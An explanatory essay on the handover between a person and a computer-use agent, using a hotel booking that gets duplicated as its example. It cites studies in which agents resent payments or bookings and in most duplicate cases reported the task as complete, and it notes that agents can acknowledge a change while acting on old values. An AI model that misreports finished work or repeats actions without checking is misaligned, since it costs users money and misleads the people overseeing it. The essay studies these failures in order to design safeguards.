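Suppose that during the takeover the person changes the date to 14 May and clicks "Book". The agent made its plan before the takeover, and the last step is still to book a room for 12 May. If the harness took no screenshots while the person was in control, the agent has no record of the new date or the click.

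A fresh screenshot is enough to show the agent that a room has been booked if the hotel's confirmation page is still open, but not if the person has gone back to the search page, which may look just as it did before the booking. The confirmation can also mislead the agent, because it is for 14 May and the agent wanted 12 May. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that keeps the desired value beside the observed one until a new observation shows that they match, and lets the user mark facts such as a settled flight booking as off limits. Such a system would make it obvious that the dates differ but not which one is right, so an agent that trusted its own date would book a second room.

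A short note can supply what the screenshot lacks. For example, "I booked it for the 14th" gives the agent the action, the date and the reason to stop. But people forget to write notes, and some notes are too vague. A click on Cloudflare's "Done" button, for instance, could mean "I logged in" or "I logged in and paid". A note can also be wrong if the person clicked "Book" and handed back control before the site rejected their card.

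CowPilot, the research agent that shows each action before taking it, automatically records the person's clicks and typing. It uses a language model to remove irrelevant events and adds the rest to the agent's history, so a click on "Book" should appear there. People finish tasks themselves quite often. When Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot with GPT-4o, the person and agent together completed nearly every task, but the agent took the final step in only 52%.

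### Checking for an existing reservation

If neither the screen nor a note shows whether the person has already booked, the agent can check their account for a reservation before it books. Most of the evidence on such checks comes from a related problem, in which the agent sends a request and gets an error that doesn't show whether the request went through.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to pay eight coworkers. The first payment, $200 to Alex, went through but returned an error. In one run the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven. In another it sent everything again, so Alex received $400. Stopping at the error would have left Alex unpaid if the payment had failed, so the agent has to check first to get the right result whether or not the payment went through.

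Checking after an error helps a lot, even if the agent never retries. In tests for *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that checked but never retried made duplicates about 20% of the time, compared with 42% for one that retried without checking. It also completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 58%. Letting the agent retry after the check brought no further gain.

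A check won't find a booking that is still being processed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests with simulated services such as billing and e-mail. The strongest models, when told to do everything exactly once, duplicated a request in 0.5% of tests where it had gone through and a check could reveal it. When the request was still in progress, the same models found nothing, tried again and made a duplicate in 56% of tests. In 90% of all tests that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

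Until a reservation appears in the hotel's list, the list looks the same as if the person had never clicked "Book". Li proves that the agent can't tell the difference by checking alone unless it knows how long a request can take, and few services publish such limits. If the hotel needs up to 60 seconds to record a booking and its list can lag by another 120, the agent has to wait three minutes before it can conclude from an empty list that no booking was made.

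Services can avoid the wait with an idempotency key, a code that the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives again. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Keys would be less useful after a takeover, because the person and the agent would probably submit separate forms with different keys, and the hotel would treat them as two bookings.

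The agents in these tests also had an advantage, because they had sent the request themselves and received an error. After a private takeover, the agent has no such warning, so it would have to check for a reservation whenever the person could have made a purchase. It would also have to search by hotel and guest, because a search for 12 May would miss a room booked for the 14th. If the person booked without an account, there may be no list of reservations to search.

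The harness can't simply block repeated bookings either. A list of the agent's own past actions wouldn't include the person's click. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) adds that matching requests by their content would catch most duplicates but could also block legitimate requests, as when a family needs two identical rooms. It recommends comparing the current state with the task, which here means checking how many rooms the person has and how many they want.

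If the agent saw nothing during the takeover and finds no reservation, it should ask "Did you already book a room?" The harness could also record that the person submitted a form, but not what was in it. That would keep the card number private and give the agent a reason to ask.

### How pilots exchange the controls

Flight instructors and their students regularly pass control back and forth. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a three-step exchange in its *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995). An instructor who wants the student to fly says "You have the flight controls." The student answers "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends looking to check that the other person has the controls.

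The student answers to show that they heard the offer, and the instructor repeats the offer to show that they heard the answer. When giving the controls back, the student keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls." The instructor can also take over without waiting for an offer, and should announce this calmly.

The FAA introduced this guidance after numerous accidents in which pilots misunderstood who was flying, and its *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* still recommends the exchange. Both documents call it a proven procedure but give no figures on how many accidents it prevents. It can't help pilots who don't use it, as in a 2014 landing described by AOPA, an American pilots' association, in which a small aircraft hit a bank of earth short of the runway. The instructor and the pilot had both realized they were too low. The instructor expected the pilot to add power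 and said nothing, and the pilot didn't react.

### What an agent's "I have control" would have to prove

The exchange pilots use to hand over control would need some changes to work for a computer-use agent. An aircraft needs someone flying it at every moment, so the biggest danger is a gap when no one is in control. When a person and an agent share a hotel form, a duplicate booking is the bigger danger.

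The rule that a pilot keeps flying until the other pilot answers still works well here. The person should keep input control until the harness confirms that the agent's input and view work. If the agent can't reconnect, as sometimes happened with ChatGPT agent, the person can finish the booking.

The spoken reply in a cockpit handover is harder to copy with an agent. A student pilot who says "I have the flight controls" has been in the cockpit the whole time and can feel the controls, but a model can produce the same sentence without having looked at the page. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then changes the starting point. In the failed run, the "From" field still shows the old starting point, and the agent reports times from there. An agent can acknowledge such a change and still act on the old value.

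To be worth as much as the student's answer, an agent's acknowledgement would have to prove four things:

- The agent's clicks reach the page, and the harness is no longer sending the person's.
- The agent has taken a screenshot since the person's last action.
- It has noticed what the person changed.
- It has changed its plan to match.

In a shared browser, the person's mouse and keyboard normally keep working, so the harness can confirm that the person has given up control but not that they have stopped typing. It can confirm the screenshot from its own records.

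For the other two, the agent has to mention something it could know only from the current page, such as "You have a room for 14 May, booking number 48213. I won't book another. Next I'll look for parking on the 14th." The person can check the number against the hotel's e-mail.

### What extra confirmations cost

An acknowledgement like this takes time because the agent has to look at the page and reason first. With Xu's average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, plus five seconds for the person to read and approve the message, three handbacks would add about 35 seconds to a task. That is a long delay for a short booking, especially if the person has turned to something else and has to come back to approve the message.

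Too many questions also make an agent less useful. Users of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, complained that it sometimes kept asking for help with steps it should have managed alone, according to Futurism's *Double Agent*. People who see such requests all day may start approving all of them without reading, including the one about a second hotel room.

The agent doesn't need the full exchange every time. After the person solves a captcha, for example, it can take a new screenshot, show one line about what it will do next, and continue. It should wait for the person's answer when it finds a change it can't explain or is about to spend money.

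The wording of a confirmation request, such as the one OpenAI has ChatGPT make before a booking, matters more than usual after a takeover. "Shall I confirm the booking?" reads the same whether or not the person already has a room. The agent could instead say, "I couldn't see what you did while you had control, and I found no reservation. Shall I book a room for 12 May?" This takes a few seconds longer to read, but it gives someone who has just booked a room for the 14th a reason to say no.
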